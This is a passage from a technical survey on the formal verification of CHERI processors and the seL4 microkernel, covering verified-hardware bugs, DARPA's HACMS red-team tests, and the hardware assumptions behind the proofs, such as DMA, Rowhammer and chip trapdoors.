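The processor therefore makes the sequence of memory requests that the ISA requires, however long it runs. It sometimes clears a tag that the ISA would keep, but this can only remove access. The researchers proved the individual parts with a model checker and combined them with an argument on paper.

### Thirty bugs and a badly timed interrupt

The work revealed around 30 bugs, nearly all in the parts that Microsoft had added for CHERI. Ploix and colleagues count four that broke monotonicity, although their detailed account describes five. The design was still immature when they started, and they expect that ordinary testing would have found some of the bugs. Many of the subtler ones appeared only when several instructions interacted, and the researchers doubt that ordinary testing would have found these.

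One of the serious bugs was in the check that a four-byte access ended within a capability's upper bound. The processor compared the address with the bound minus four. If the bound was zero, the subtraction wrapped around to nearly 2³², so almost any address passed. The developers needed several attempts to fix the bug.

Another bug involved an interrupt. When an interrupt arrives, the processor saves the capability for the running code, with its address set to the next instruction, so that the program can resume later. A compressed capability's bounds share their upper bits with its address, so moving the address too far can change the bounds. The processor normally checks for this and clears the tag if the bounds would change. The designers left out the check in this case because they believed the processor would already have rejected any instruction address outside the program's bounds.

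A slow memory response could let the processor change a capability's bounds without clearing its tag. Suppose a program jumps to an address far outside its bounds. The processor updates its address register, requests the instruction from memory, and raises a fault only when memory responds. If an interrupt arrives during the wait, the processor saves the capability with the forbidden address. The saved capability is still tagged as valid, but its bounds have moved, so it covers memory that it didn't cover before.

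No proof about the ISA could have caught this bug, because the ISA was correct. The ISA definition treats instruction fetch as instantaneous, so it doesn't represent the few clock cycles in which the mistake happened.

The researchers also applied their method to the ordinary Ibex processor, which has no CHERI support and had already gone through extensive testing. They found a bug in its memory protection too. After certain changes to the protection settings, the processor checked the next instruction against the old settings.

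For this proof, the researchers had to modify the ISA definition slightly, so the processor matches their version and not Microsoft's original. They left out debugging features and the arithmetic of multiplication and division, and assumed that memory always responds within ten clock cycles. They also assumed that any capability arriving from memory is well formed, but a faulty device with direct memory access could violate that assumption.

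### Checking security without an ISA

Proving that a processor matches its ISA establishes the processor's security only if the ISA is secure. The two monotonicity proofs described above are for CHERI-MIPS and Morello. CHERIoT's ISA differs from both, so neither proof automatically applies to it.

*VeriCHERI* (Duque Antón, Müller and colleagues, 2024) avoids this problem by checking security properties directly on CHERIoT-Ibex's RTL, without using an ISA definition. The method divides memory into the part that the running task's capabilities cover and the protected part, which they don't. The model checker searches for a way the processor could read or write an arbitrary protected address. Since the address is arbitrary, one proof covers every protected address. A further property, called weak monotonicity, is that an address protected in one clock cycle is still protected in the next, unless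 control has passed to another task.

To state these properties, the researchers had to list every place in the processor that can hold a capability. Whenever they missed one, the model checker reported a false violation. After nine failed attempts they had a complete list of 40 places, and the proof of weak monotonicity succeeded.

They found two security bugs. The first was in the setup guide, which reversed the meaning of the input pin that turns on the processor's CHERI protection. An engineer who followed the guide would have turned protection off. The second affected instructions that store a capability, which takes two memory writes. The processor checked the bounds only for the first write, so the second write could go outside them.

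Checking a fourth property, which compares two runs with different protected data, revealed a timing leak. When a program tries to jump to a forbidden address, two bits of the data stored there affect how long the processor takes to stop the jump. Ploix and colleagues acknowledge that their own method can't detect leaks like this, because the ISA doesn't describe timing.

VeriCHERI took about two person-months, compared with nearly four person-years for the Morello proof and its preparation, but it proves less. A processor that added numbers incorrectly could still pass, so Duque Antón and colleagues recommend using VeriCHERI alongside ordinary verification. Weak monotonicity also concerns everything a task can access, not individual pointers. If a bug let a program stretch a pointer from one of its own objects to another, the property would still hold because the task could access nothing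 new. The method therefore provides better evidence of isolation between compartments than of memory safety inside them.

### A larger processor

*COSMIC verification* (Ploix and van der Maas, 2026), a talk given in March 2026, described work on CVA6-CHERI, a larger processor that keeps a list of unfinished instructions and sends them to several execution units. The list makes induction harder. A wrong result might stay in it for any number of cycles before the processor makes the result final, so assuming that the last *k* cycles were correct doesn't rule out such an error. The verifiers therefore prove that each result is correct as soon as it enters the list.

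By then they had proved that ordinary arithmetic instructions, instructions that manipulate capabilities, and jumps that don't cause a fault all put the right values in the main registers. They had found five bugs, including two in an instruction that sets bounds. They had not yet covered memory accesses, faults, the control registers or the register that holds the address of the current instruction. Since the processor enforces bounds when a program accesses memory, the most important part of the proof was still missing.

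### Proofs about the software

Even a perfect processor can't protect a system if trusted software leaves a powerful capability where an untrusted program can find it. The routine that unseals objects in CHERIoT's operating system handles such a capability every time it runs. The hardware supports only a few object types, so the operating system creates more by storing a type in a short header at the start of each sealed object. To open an object, a program passes it to the routine with a key for that type. The routine unseals the object with its own master key, checks that the type in the header matches the program's key, and returns a capability that covers everything in the object except the header.

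*Formal Verification of Capability-Safety in the CHERIoT-Ibex Processor* (Rosemeyer, 2025), an Oxford master's thesis, verifies the routine's 22 machine-code instructions running on the processor's RTL. This removes both the compiler and the ISA definition from the trusted computing base. seL4's binary proof relies on a model of the Arm ISA, but it covers a whole kernel.

The proof had to show that neither the master key nor anything derived from it remains in a register when the routine ends. The object's capability could appear only in its original sealed form or in its correctly unsealed form, without the header. The routine can finish in seven ways, and a fault can interrupt it at any of 18 instructions, so Rosemeyer had 25 exits to check. The longest proof took about four hours.

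One of the 25 failed and exposed a new bug. Right after unsealing an object, the routine reads the type from its header. If the object is shorter than 16 bytes, this read can go out of bounds and fault, leaving the unsealed capability, header included, in a register. According to a comment in the code, the read would not fault. SCI Semiconductor, which helps develop the operating system, confirmed the bug. The bug is entirely in the software and doesn't violate monotonicity, because the processor followed its rules at every step.

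The proof assumes that every object is long enough and has the right permissions. It also assumes that interrupts are off, that memory responds within one cycle, and that no other register holds a copy of the sensitive capabilities when the routine starts.

Rosemeyer also looked at the switcher, the most privileged part of the operating system, which saves and restores registers when the processor switches between threads or compartments. The thesis covers only a short stretch of the switcher's code. It assumes that no memory access in that stretch fails and that the capabilities the code loads from memory are unrelated to the one it must protect. The rest of the switcher is much more complicated, and verifying it would require a model of what memory contains.

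### What someone who relies on a compartment gets

Suppose that the ISA is monotonic, the chip implements it correctly, and a program runs the image decoder in a compartment. Until the decoder hands over control, it can read, change or execute only what the capabilities in Reach(*s*) covered at the start. The program's author can work out Reach(*s*) from what the decoder receives, without reading its code.

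The programmer has to work out the whole set of capabilities a component can reach. Suppose a program gives its image decoder a read-only capability for a record about the image, and the record contains a writable pointer to the program's settings. The decoder can't change the record, but it can load the pointer and change the settings. To prevent this, the program can remove the permission to load capabilities from the one it gives the decoder. The decoder can then read the pointer's bits but gets them without a tag.

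Monotonicity doesn't guarantee that the decoder will produce a correct picture or finish, so the system needs a timer interrupt to stop a decoder that runs forever. It also doesn't establish what the decoder can learn from timing.

Each time the program calls the decoder, the guarantee restarts from whatever the decoder can reach at that point, including capabilities it saved during earlier calls. Monotonicity does not revoke those capabilities, so a program that lends the decoder a temporary buffer must revoke the capability before reusing the memory.

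## Whole systems built on seL4 and CHERI

seL4 can keep a web browser away from a password store, but it can't remove the bugs inside either program. Most useful software is old and large, and nobody has written specifications for it, so verifying all of it isn't realistic. People who build whole systems on seL4 therefore confine the old software and keep the critical functions outside it. CHERI can add a second layer by limiting what a memory bug can do within a program.

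### Linux in a virtual machine

A virtual machine (VM) imitates a complete computer, so an operating system such as Linux can run inside it almost unchanged. On seL4, the kernel handles the parts that need full control of the processor, and an ordinary program called the virtual machine monitor does the rest. Each VM has its own monitor, and the kernel confines both the monitor and its guest operating system. An attacker who breaks out of Linux into the monitor gains only the monitor's capabilities, and a monitor that crashes stops only its own guest.

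Moving a whole system into one VM doesn't make it safer, because an attacker who breaks in can still reach everything inside. *Formally Verified Software in the Real World* treats this as the first of four steps. John Launchbury of DARPA named the process "seismic security retrofit", after the strengthening of old buildings against earthquakes:

1. Run the existing system in a single VM.
2. Split it into several VMs, with as little communication between them as possible.
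3. Rewrite the most important parts as native programs, which run directly on seL4 without Linux.
4. Work out what an attacker could do from each part.

Boeing's engineers applied these steps to a helicopter's mission computer, which communicates with the ground and directs the separate computer that flies the aircraft. They first split its software into a VM for ground communication, a VM for camera-based navigation, and a native program for the network. They then replaced the ground communication VM with native programs, leaving only the camera and WiFi software running on Linux.

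### The HACMS vehicles

The helicopter was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how DARPA hired a red team of professional hackers to attack the vehicles at the start of the program and after each of three 18-month phases. The team had the source code and all the design documents but was not allowed physical access, and everyone assumed that the hardware worked correctly. Fisher adds in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the team also attended design meetings.

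The researchers developed their methods on a small quadcopter, and Boeing then applied them to its Unmanned Little Bird, a 32-foot helicopter that can fly itself or carry a pilot. The red team broke into both vehicles when they were running their original software. The attackers connected to the quadcopter in flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They broke into the helicopter in less than an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018) in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. They got in through configuration and memory problems in other companies' components, and could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere.

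In the first phase, the researchers rewrote most of the quadcopter's software in Ivory, a language that rules out memory errors. The new software had about 80,000 lines. The researchers proved that the quadcopter would discard any message that was malformed or lacked the right credentials. The red team then spent six weeks trying to disrupt the quadcopter by radio and failed.

In the second phase, the researchers gave the quadcopter a separate mission computer running seL4, with this arrangement:

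- A Linux VM held the camera and WiFi software, which the researchers assumed an attacker would control.
- A native encryption component held the secret keys and checked every command from the ground.
- Another native component carried approved commands to the flight computer.

The Linux VM could exchange messages with the encryption component but could not access its memory, and had no direct connection to the flight computer. To affect the flight, an attacker in the VM would have to break seL4's isolation or manipulate the encryption component through messages.

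### What the attackers achieved

This time the red team also started inside the vehicles. The researchers gave it root access to the Linux VM, so it could run any code there. It tried to get out of the VM or disrupt the flight. After six weeks it had done neither on either vehicle, and its remote attacks had also failed. In one test, it attacked from inside the VM while the quadcopter was flying. It destroyed the camera application, but everything the quadcopter needed to fly kept working.

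Air & Space Forces Magazine reports that, in a demonstration on an unprotected quadcopter, the red team broke in through a flaw in the camera software, overwrote the encryption keys for the radio link, and flew the craft back to its own base.

In the last phase, the researchers tested threats from insiders and suppliers. The helicopter faced two attacks during a flight in February 2017, with a safety pilot aboard. A virus from an infected device plugged into the data-logging USB socket tried to spread to the rest of the mission computer and disable the camera. Malicious camera software also tried to reroute the helicopter into simulated forbidden airspace. The attacks compromised some subsystems, but the virus didn't reach its target and the route didn't change.

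### Has no other software withstood such an attack?

In HACMS, the red team attacked the original software and the rebuilt software, but the published accounts describe no test of a rival secure kernel under the same conditions. The results therefore can't show that seL4 survived an attack that no other software has withstood.

The quadcopter that survived the first six weeks didn't run seL4. It used a simpler operating system, and Trustworthy Systems' *SMACCM* dates the addition of an seL4 mission computer to August 2015. The quadcopter therefore withstood at least the remote attack without seL4, in large part because of Ivory and the message checks. The evidence about seL4 comes from the root-access tests.

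The red team's final report, which Cofer and colleagues quote, makes a more limited claim, that the vehicles are resilient against "most forms of attack" to a degree "rarely seen" in systems already in use. The tests excluded radio jamming, faulty hardware and attackers with physical access. They also ended in 2017, before AI systems could search software for flaws.

DARPA's *HACMS* goes further and says the attackers in the helicopter's camera partition were "mathematically guaranteed" to stay there. The proofs didn't establish that guarantee. The quadcopter's mission computer had a 32-bit Arm processor, and the version of seL4 that hosts Linux on those processors still has no integrity or confidentiality proof. The helicopter's original mission computer had an Intel-compatible processor, and Heiser dates seL4's verification for that type to 2018, a year after the flight. If Boeing kept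 that processor, the helicopter flew with an unverified kernel.

Most of the tool that assembled the vehicles' software was also unverified. Ivory prevents memory errors, but it doesn't guarantee that the encryption component's logic is correct. The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a proof. The designers accepted this because only the mission computer could reach the flight computer.

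The tests are therefore stronger evidence for the design than for the theorems. Skilled attackers who already controlled one part of an aircraft's computer couldn't reach the flight controls, even though parts of the system had no proof. Few systems have passed a test that gives attackers such a strong starting position. At the 2021 DEF CON hacking conference, DARPA challenged attendees to steal the quadcopter, and nobody succeeded, according to Heiser's *seL4*. That is weaker evidence because a conference challenge gives attackers much less time than six weeks of paid work.

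### Adding CHERI to seL4

The weakest part of the HACMS design was the camera VM, which ran ordinary Linux. seL4 limited what an attacker could do from inside the VM, but a single memory bug could still give the attacker everything in it. Native programs have the same problem. The helicopter's network component was ordinary C code, and an attacker who took it over could have inserted or altered packets, though encryption would have kept those packets from passing as genuine commands.

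seL4 separates address spaces from each other, and CHERI-seL4 adds CHERI's protection inside each one. The kernel enables the processor's CHERI features and saves CHERI capabilities when it switches between programs. Programmers can then recompile their C programs for CHERI.

The University of Cambridge's *CHERI-seL4* describes its system as experimental. The system has no formal verification, and seL4's maintainers haven't merged it into the main version of the kernel. Native programs get CHERI's protection against forged pointers and out-of-bounds access, but not temporal safety or compartments, because nobody has built the supporting software they need on seL4. Use-after-free bugs in native programs therefore remain dangerous.

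The CHERI Alliance maintains the current version and has kept its changes to the kernel small, partly to make later verification easier. An earlier, now unmaintained research version explored more ambitious ideas, such as running the kernel itself with CHERI pointers. The project is small, with about four member organizations working on it or interested in it in April 2025 (CHERI Alliance, 2025).

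The release includes CHERI-Microkit, a framework in which developers list a system's components and the permitted connections between them. It can run recompiled C programs, ordinary C programs and Rust programs side by side, each in its own address space. Developers can try it on an emulator, several experimental RISC-V processors and Morello.

Guest operating systems can use more of CHERI than native programs because they bring their own supporting software. In a proof of concept on Morello, CHERI-seL4 runs two VMs, one with CheriBSD and one with CHERI-Linux, a version of Linux adapted to CHERI. The virtual machine monitors are memory-safe too. If an attacker sends a malformed image that triggers an overflow in a program in the Linux VM, CHERI may stop the overflow before the attacker gains control. If the attacker gets in some other way, seL4 should still keep them out of the CheriBSD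 VM.

This layering would have helped with the HACMS camera. But an attack that CHERI stops can still crash the camera software, so the critical functions would have to stay outside the VM, as before.

### When programs exchange CHERI capabilities

A CHERI capability contains addresses but doesn't record which address space they belong to. Agrawal explains in *Experience of running hybrid CHERI userspace on seL4* why this is dangerous in a microkernel system, where programs constantly send each other messages.

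Suppose program A runs an image decoder in a compartment. The decoder has a CHERI capability only for a buffer at 0x1000, and A keeps a key at 0x5000. Program B is working with the decoder and has a valid capability for its own memory from 0x0000 to 0x10000. If the kernel lets B send that capability to the decoder, the tag stays valid but the addresses now refer to A's memory, so the decoder can read the key. The compartment inside A has failed, even though the MMU still keeps A and B apart and the processor has applied its rules correctly.

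Agrawal, who worked on an early port of seL4 to Morello as an intern at Arm in 2022, planned to give seL4's endpoints permissions that control whether messages can carry CHERI capabilities. Shared memory would need a similar restriction.

Agrawal also considered replacing seL4 capabilities with CHERI capabilities, but concluded that the two were too different.

### What a joint proof would have to add

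The early port changed about 500 lines of code, and that was enough to invalidate seL4's proof for the version it modified. The CHERI Alliance version leaves the kernel unchanged when CHERI is off, so the existing proofs can still apply to a build without it. With CHERI on, a proof of the combined system would have to cover several things that neither project has proved:

- **Tags in memory.** seL4's model of memory has no tags. The model would need them, and the proof would have to show that the kernel preserves a tag only when the receiving program may have the capability.
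- **Registers.** If the kernel left one program's CHERI capability in a register when switching to another, the second program could use it. Proofcraft recently solved a related problem on 64-bit Arm, where some registers can keep their contents after a switch. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) report that this required new proof techniques.
- **Page tables.** Morello's monotonicity theorem assumes that they stay fixed, but seL4 changes them whenever an authorized program asks. The proof would have to show that no compartment can use such a change to put another compartment's secret behind a CHERI capability it already holds.
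- **Compartments in the policy.** seL4's integrity theorem has no way to separate two compartments that share an address space. A joint theorem would need a finer policy, and a proof that the system starts with its CHERI capabilities in the right places.

Researchers used Isabelle for both seL4's proofs and the Morello proof, which should make the proofs easier to combine. But much of the current work targets RISC-V, which neither monotonicity proof covers.

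CHERI's supporters and seL4's developers also disagree about how much software anyone will be able to verify. In July 2025 Hesham Almatary, the contact for the CHERI-seL4 working group, wrote on seL4's mailing list that verification suits a slowly changing kernel but is impractical for a large operating system on top of it. Heiser (2025) called this a "somewhat courageous statement" and argued that high-assurance systems don't change quickly and that researchers are making verification more routine. He agreed that safety within an address space is useful.

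### Drivers, networks and files

seL4 has no file system, network code or general device drivers, and Heiser calls it "the assembly language of" operating systems. Its developers expected other people to build the rest. After more than a decade, he concluded that the community hadn't delivered a secure operating system, and that good design on seL4 required expertise that few people had. He admits that his own group contributed some poor designs.

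His group is now building LionsOS, an open-source system for embedded devices. Each component is a small program in its own address space, and the designer fixes the permitted connections in advance. For example, an incoming network packet passes through these components:

1. The driver takes the packet from the network card.
2. A second component works out which program the packet is for.
3. If necessary, a third component copies the packet into that program's memory.
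4. The program's own networking library interprets it.

The library has over 16,000 lines, but each program has its own copy, so a bug in it puts only that program at risk. In a prototype payment terminal, the trusted parts of LionsOS were 15 modules and libraries averaging 210 lines each. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver in 569 lines, compared with 4,775 for the Linux driver for the same hardware. LionsOS switches between programs about ten times to handle a packet, compared with twice on Linux, but it still performed better in Heiser's tests because it runs less code.

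Small components should also be cheaper to verify. The effort grows roughly with the square of the specification's size, *n*. If developers could split a system into *k* equal parts and verify each separately, the effort would fall from *n*² to

*k*(*n*/*k*)² = *n*²/*k*.

Ten parts would then take a tenth of the effort. Heiser considers this highly optimistic, since the parts' specifications would almost certainly add up to more than the original specification.

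His group writes some drivers in Pancake, a language designed for verification. A programmer adds statements about what the code should do, and an automatic prover checks them. The group first succeeded with a fast Ethernet driver. At the seL4 Summit in September 2026, the company Galois described using a different tool to verify an existing C driver for a deployed system. Other researchers have verified C code for UDP, a basic internet protocol.

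A driver proof also needs a model of the device, because a command that looks correct can still make the hardware misbehave. Galois reconstructed its model from Intel's datasheet. Liam Murphy, a researcher in Heiser's group, warns that datasheets are often wrong or incomplete. He is instead deriving specifications from the circuit designs of an open-source chip, which gives a better basis for proofs but is only possible for hardware whose designs are public.

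Heiser expects the verification of LionsOS to finish in 2027. In 2025 he said the main challenge was combining the separate proofs. Two components can each meet their specifications and still fail together, for instance if each waits for the other to send a message first. HACMS left a similar gap. Its researchers had proofs about the kernel and some of the generated communication code, but only an informal argument connecting those proofs to the security of the whole vehicle.

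If LionsOS has no native driver for a device, it can run a Linux driver in a separate VM. This slows the device down and makes it depend on a huge amount of unverified code, so Heiser advises against it for safety-critical devices. The rest of the system is still protected if the hardware also restricts which memory the device can access.

### Where people use seL4

The electric carmaker NIO uses seL4 in an operating system for its vehicles, starting with the ONVO L60 in 2024. The company MEP has built it into a system for voice communication between aircraft and the ground. Several defense forces use a secure communication device based on seL4. MIT Lincoln Laboratory has built a satellite operating system on it. Kry10 sells an seL4-based operating system for industrial and other embedded equipment.

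These products show that seL4 is practical, but not that it has resisted serious attacks. A product may run a kernel configuration that lacks a complete proof, such as a multicore version, so buyers need to ask which configuration it runs and what the rest of the trusted code does.

Many organizations adopt seL4 gradually because they can't replace all their software at once. DornerWorks is building tools that let satellite operators start by running their old flight software in a VM, then move applications out of it one at a time. ABB, which makes control systems for energy and transport, has evaluated seL4 for running critical and ordinary software on the same hardware. It wants to update the ordinary software without recertifying the critical functions.

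Regulation may create more demand. The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act, which applies fully from December 2027, sets security requirements for digital products. The draft standard for operating systems originally didn't mention formal verification, so the maker of a verified kernel would still have had to supply weaker evidence, such as a scan of the code for memory errors. Andronick, who heads the seL4 Foundation, proposed adding proofs of functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality as ways to meet the requirements. The standard's drafters have accepted all three but haven't yet finalized the text.

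## Assumptions about hardware, memory and manufacture

A company that relies on seL4's proofs has to check that their assumptions hold for its own product. Timing channels aside, the seL4 Foundation lists six assumptions: assembly code, boot code, the management of caches and address translation, virtual memory, DMA, and hardware that works as modeled. According to an older version of seL4's list, the developers had to fit the proof into the limited resources of a research project. Further proofs could remove some of these assumptions, but others concern physical objects, and people have to check those by other means.

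### Code that people checked by hand

The kernel has about 340 lines of assembly on Arm and a similar amount on other processors. This code runs when the processor enters or leaves the kernel, and when the kernel operates the hardware directly. Every theorem depends on this code being correct. For example, if it failed to restore a register when leaving the kernel, a program could resume with another program's value in that register, even if all the C code was correct.

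About 1,200 lines of boot code run before any program starts. All the theorems also depend on this code to establish the invariants, because the developers proved that each kernel operation preserves invariants that already hold. If the boot code left two kernel objects overlapping in memory, isolation could fail later without any further mistake.

The kernel also has to manage the processor's caches. One of them, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB), holds copies of recently used page table entries. When the kernel takes a page away from a program, it must make the processor discard the copied entry. Otherwise the program could keep writing to the page, which would violate integrity even though the page tables were correct. The developers assume that the code for this is correct and has no side effects on the rest of the kernel. The cache bug they fixed in July 2026 was in this part of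 seL4.

Proofs could remove all three assumptions. At least two research groups have verified assembly code and hardware management of this kind, and seL4's developers proved an earlier version of the boot code correct down to an executable specification. The foundation says that combining such results in a single framework is still a scientific challenge. Until then, people review the code by hand. This is feasible for about 1,500 lines, but the July bug shows that reviewers can miss errors.

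The assumption about virtual memory is subtler. The developers fully verified how seL4 sets up page tables for programs, but the kernel also accesses its own memory through page tables, and the proof uses a simpler model for that. In the model, if the kernel writes 5 to an address and reads it back, it gets 5. On a real machine, it might get something else if it changed the address's mapping in between. The developers identified conditions that prevent this and proved that the kernel meets them. Isabelle can't check whether they identified every necessary condition, so an oversight could undermine functional correctness and everything that depends on it. A more detailed model of memory could close this gap as well.

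### Devices that reach memory on their own

Suppose the network driver from the earlier example controls a card that uses DMA. The driver tells the card where in memory to put the next packet. If an attacker has taken over the driver, the card may overwrite the kernel. The MMU doesn't stop this, because the data never passes through the processor. None of seL4's theorems then apply, even though the hardware isn't broken and the kernel has no bug.

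Klein wrote on seL4's mailing list in 2015 that the kernel generally can't enforce the absence of DMA, so whoever builds a system has to validate the assumption for that system. Some simple systems can do without DMA devices, or give no program access to them. Otherwise the builders can verify the drivers, though they still have to trust the devices. *sDDF Design* (Heiser, Chubb and colleagues, 2024) helps with this by stating what seL4's device driver framework assumes about hardware.

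The builders can also use an IOMMU, which checks each address a device uses against tables that the kernel controls, much as the MMU does for programs. cmr, a poster on the same mailing list, calls the IOMMU critical because each device on a modern machine can start DMA without going through a central controller. seL4's *Frequently Asked Questions* mentions versions of the kernel that manage an IOMMU on Arm and Intel processors, but nobody has verified them. At present, designers who want to run an untrusted driver for a DMA device have to give up the verified kernel.

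According to Oracle's *Writing Device Drivers*, devices on some systems can bypass the IOMMU by using 64-bit addresses, and could then corrupt any part of main memory. Klein's statement to the list that with an IOMMU "seL4 is in control and you're fine" is therefore too optimistic as a general rule. An IOMMU replaces an assumption about every device with an assumption about one piece of hardware, which is much easier to check but still needs checking.

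A driver can also do damage without DMA. On some processors, writing to a read-only device register can halt the whole system. The seL4 Foundation therefore requires designers either to verify any driver with access to such registers or to put a verified component between the driver and the registers to check what the driver does.

### One flipped bit in a page table

seL4's developers assume that the hardware works as modeled, which includes memory keeping whatever the processor last wrote to it. Suppose the driver's log page is physical page number 512, and the key store's keys are in page 768. An entry in the driver's page table maps one of the driver's addresses to page 512, with permission to read and write. In binary, the two page numbers differ by a single digit:

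512 = 1000000000

768 = 1100000000

If that digit flips in the driver's page table, the entry points to page 768. The next time the processor reads the entry, the driver gains access to the keys. Even a driver that isn't malicious will now overwrite a key when it writes an ordinary log message.

Authority confinement is the theorem that fits(*p*, *s*) and *s* → *s′* imply fits(*p*, *s′*). Let *s* be the state before the flip and *s\** the state after it. In *s\**, the driver can write to the keys, which the policy *p* forbids, so fits(*p*, *s\**) is false. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the arrow stands only for steps that the model allows, and none of them leads from *s* to *s\**. After the flip, neither authority confinement nor integrity applies, because both theorems require a state that fits the policy.

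In short, the developers proved an implication:

(the hardware behaves as modeled) ⇒ (the driver can't change the keys).

An implication is still true when its first half is false, but it then gives no information about its second half.

CHERI wouldn't catch the error either. The driver's capability for its log page contains a virtual address, not a physical one. Its tag, permissions and bounds are still correct, so the processor allows the access and then follows the corrupted page-table entry. The Morello proof excludes this case by treating the page tables as fixed.

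No proof about software can remove this assumption, and the seL4 Foundation points out that testing doesn't help against a cosmic ray either. Better hardware, such as error-correcting code (ECC) memory, does help. ECC memory stores extra bits with each block of data so that the machine can detect and repair a single flipped bit. In the example, it would restore the number 512 before the driver could use the wrong page.

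### Flips by accident and on purpose

Bit flips are more common than one might expect. *CHERI under Fault Injection*, a master's thesis (Schreyer, 2026), cites figures from an engineer at Mozilla, the maker of Firefox. Of roughly 470,000 crash reports in one week, about 25,000 showed signs of a possible bit flip, and the engineer thought the true number was at least twice as high. A single faulty machine may crash many times, so these figures don't mean that one computer in twenty has bad memory.

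A random bit flip is unlikely to break isolation. If a computer has 8 GB of memory and its page tables take up 64 KB, only about one flip in 130,000 will hit a page table, and many of those will probably just cause a crash.

Attackers can flip bits in memory deliberately. Memory chips store each bit as an electric charge in rows of tiny cells. When a program accesses one row repeatedly, it can disturb the neighboring rows enough to flip bits in them. Researchers first described this effect, known as Rowhammer, in 2014. In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim (2019) call it perhaps the first circuit-level failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability. The flips occur in consistently predictable places, which makes them far more useful to an attacker than flips caused by radiation.

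On a vulnerable chip, a program that only reads its own memory might change a page table in the next row of memory, although in seL4's model those reads change nothing. The integrity theorem covers every instruction the program could run, but only the effects those instructions have in the model.

Some attackers have used Rowhammer to gain full control of a system by flipping bits in page tables, according to *Intrinsic Rowhammer PUFs* (2019). Others started inside a virtual machine and broke the memory isolation of Xen, a program that hosts virtual machines. These attacks weren't against seL4, but its proofs don't protect against them because the attacks violate one of the proofs' assumptions. *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* (2026) cites attacks published this year on DDR5, a recent generation of memory, and on the page tables of graphics processors.

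*Thunderhammer* (Dumitru, Kennell and colleagues, 2025) shows that malicious devices attached to an internal slot or a Thunderbolt port can also cause bit flips in DDR4 memory. An IOMMU may not prevent this, because it restricts which addresses a device can access, and the flips happen in rows next to the ones accessed.

ECC memory makes Rowhammer harder, but an attacker who flips several bits in the same block may cause more errors than the error-correcting code can fix. Designers can also keep untrusted programs' memory physically away from page tables and secrets. seL4 suits this approach because it lets designers decide which physical memory each component gets. They would still need to know how the memory chip arranges its rows and test whether the separation works.

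Hardware also has to run within its operating conditions. People with physical access can break this assumption by disturbing a chip's voltage, clock or temperature. Schreyer notes that software can sometimes do this too, through a processor's power-management controls. The designer of an seL4 system should therefore deny untrusted components access to those controls.

### What faults do to CHERI

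In *Arm Morello Programme*, CHERI designers Watson, Barnes and colleagues (2023) write that they neither intend nor expect Morello to resist Rowhammer or power glitching, because Arm didn't design the underlying Neoverse N1 to resist them. A diagram by the CHERI Alliance (2025) shows a tag controller between a CHERI processor and ordinary off-chip memory. If a design keeps its tags in that memory, those tags can flip like any other bits.

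Schreyer tested the consequences by adding faults to an emulator of a CHERI RISC-V processor. A single fault was enough to defeat each of several guarantees:

| What the fault affects | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A validity tag, changed from 0 to 1 | The processor accepts ordinary data as a capability |
| A capability's bounds | A pointer to one object can reach its neighbors |
| The record of freed memory that guides revocation | An old pointer survives the sweep and can reach the next object in that memory |
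| The check on a write | The write goes ahead without any check of the tag or bounds |

A tag that flips from 1 to 0 is much less dangerous, because the program faults when it next uses the capability.

The faults in the emulator always hit the right bit at the right moment, so these results don't show how difficult the attacks would be on a real chip. Schreyer treats the fault counts as lower limits. CHERI still made the attacks harder, since an attacker on an ordinary processor could have exploited the same kinds of program bugs without any fault. A more elaborate attack failed, partly because it would have required restoring at least eight tags with a separate fault for each.

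ECC can protect the tags, the capabilities and the record of freed memory. A chip could also store a cryptographic code for each capability's fields and verify it on every use. Skipped checks need a different remedy. Repeating the instruction afterward would be too late, because the same instruction performs both the check and the write. Schreyer suggests a separate check before the write, or a second circuit that repeats the check, so that an attacker would have to cause two faults. Duplicate circuits are expensive, and engineers mainly use them in safety-critical processors such as those in aircraft.

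### Processors that break their own rules

A design mistake can also make a processor violate the model without any outside disturbance. Ploix and colleagues found one such mistake, a memory protection bug in the ordinary Ibex processor.

In 2024, researchers at CISPA, a German research center, disclosed a more serious defect called GhostWrite. It affects the XuanTie C910, a RISC-V processor from the Chinese company T-Head. Some of the processor's vector instructions, which handle many numbers at once, used physical addresses directly instead of going through the page tables, so any program could write anywhere in memory. The remedy was to switch off the vector instructions.

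On a chip with such a defect, seL4 could fill in every page table correctly and still protect nothing. The defect is present in every copy of the chip from the start, whereas a cosmic ray affects one machine for a while. CHERI might limit the damage if the tag controller still handled the faulty writes, because it would clear the tag of any capability they overwrote and so prevent an attacker from using them to forge one. But page tables have no tags, so the attacker could still rewrite them.

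A proof that a processor's design matches its ISA can remove part of this assumption, as it did for CHERIoT-Ibex. Nobody has proved this for a processor as complex as Morello, so buyers of such chips have to rely on the manufacturer's testing and its published lists of known defects.

### Chips that differ from their design

A proof about hardware applies to a design, which a factory then turns into a chip. During this process, someone could add a trapdoor, a hidden circuit that gives an attacker access after a secret signal. The proof would still be valid for the design, but it would not apply to the chip that people use.

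Testing is unlikely to find a trapdoor. If the signal that activates it is one particular 128-bit number, a tester who tries a billion numbers a second would need about 10²² years to try them all. Researchers have also demonstrated trapdoors that are built from analog effects and are extremely hard to detect.

CHERI doesn't protect against a trapdoor in the chip. Its checks are circuits on the same chip, so a trapdoor could set a validity tag or disable bounds checking. seL4 is equally exposed, since a trapdoor could put a program into kernel mode.

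Peterson and colleagues call the supply chain the hardest problem in secure computing after insecure operating systems. They think the US National Security Agency has probably already required Intel and AMD to install trapdoors. They infer this from secret orders that forced software companies to disclose user data, and they discount denials because the penalties for revealing such an order are severe. This evidence is weak, because handing over data is very different from altering a chip, and they offer no direct evidence that any manufacturer has installed a trapdoor. But they are right that a buyer can't rule out a trapdoor.

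They suggest starting with an open processor design that has a proof comparable to seL4's, so that outsiders could look for trapdoors in the design. CHERIoT-Ibex now comes fairly close to this for small devices. However, an open design does not protect against changes made at the factory.

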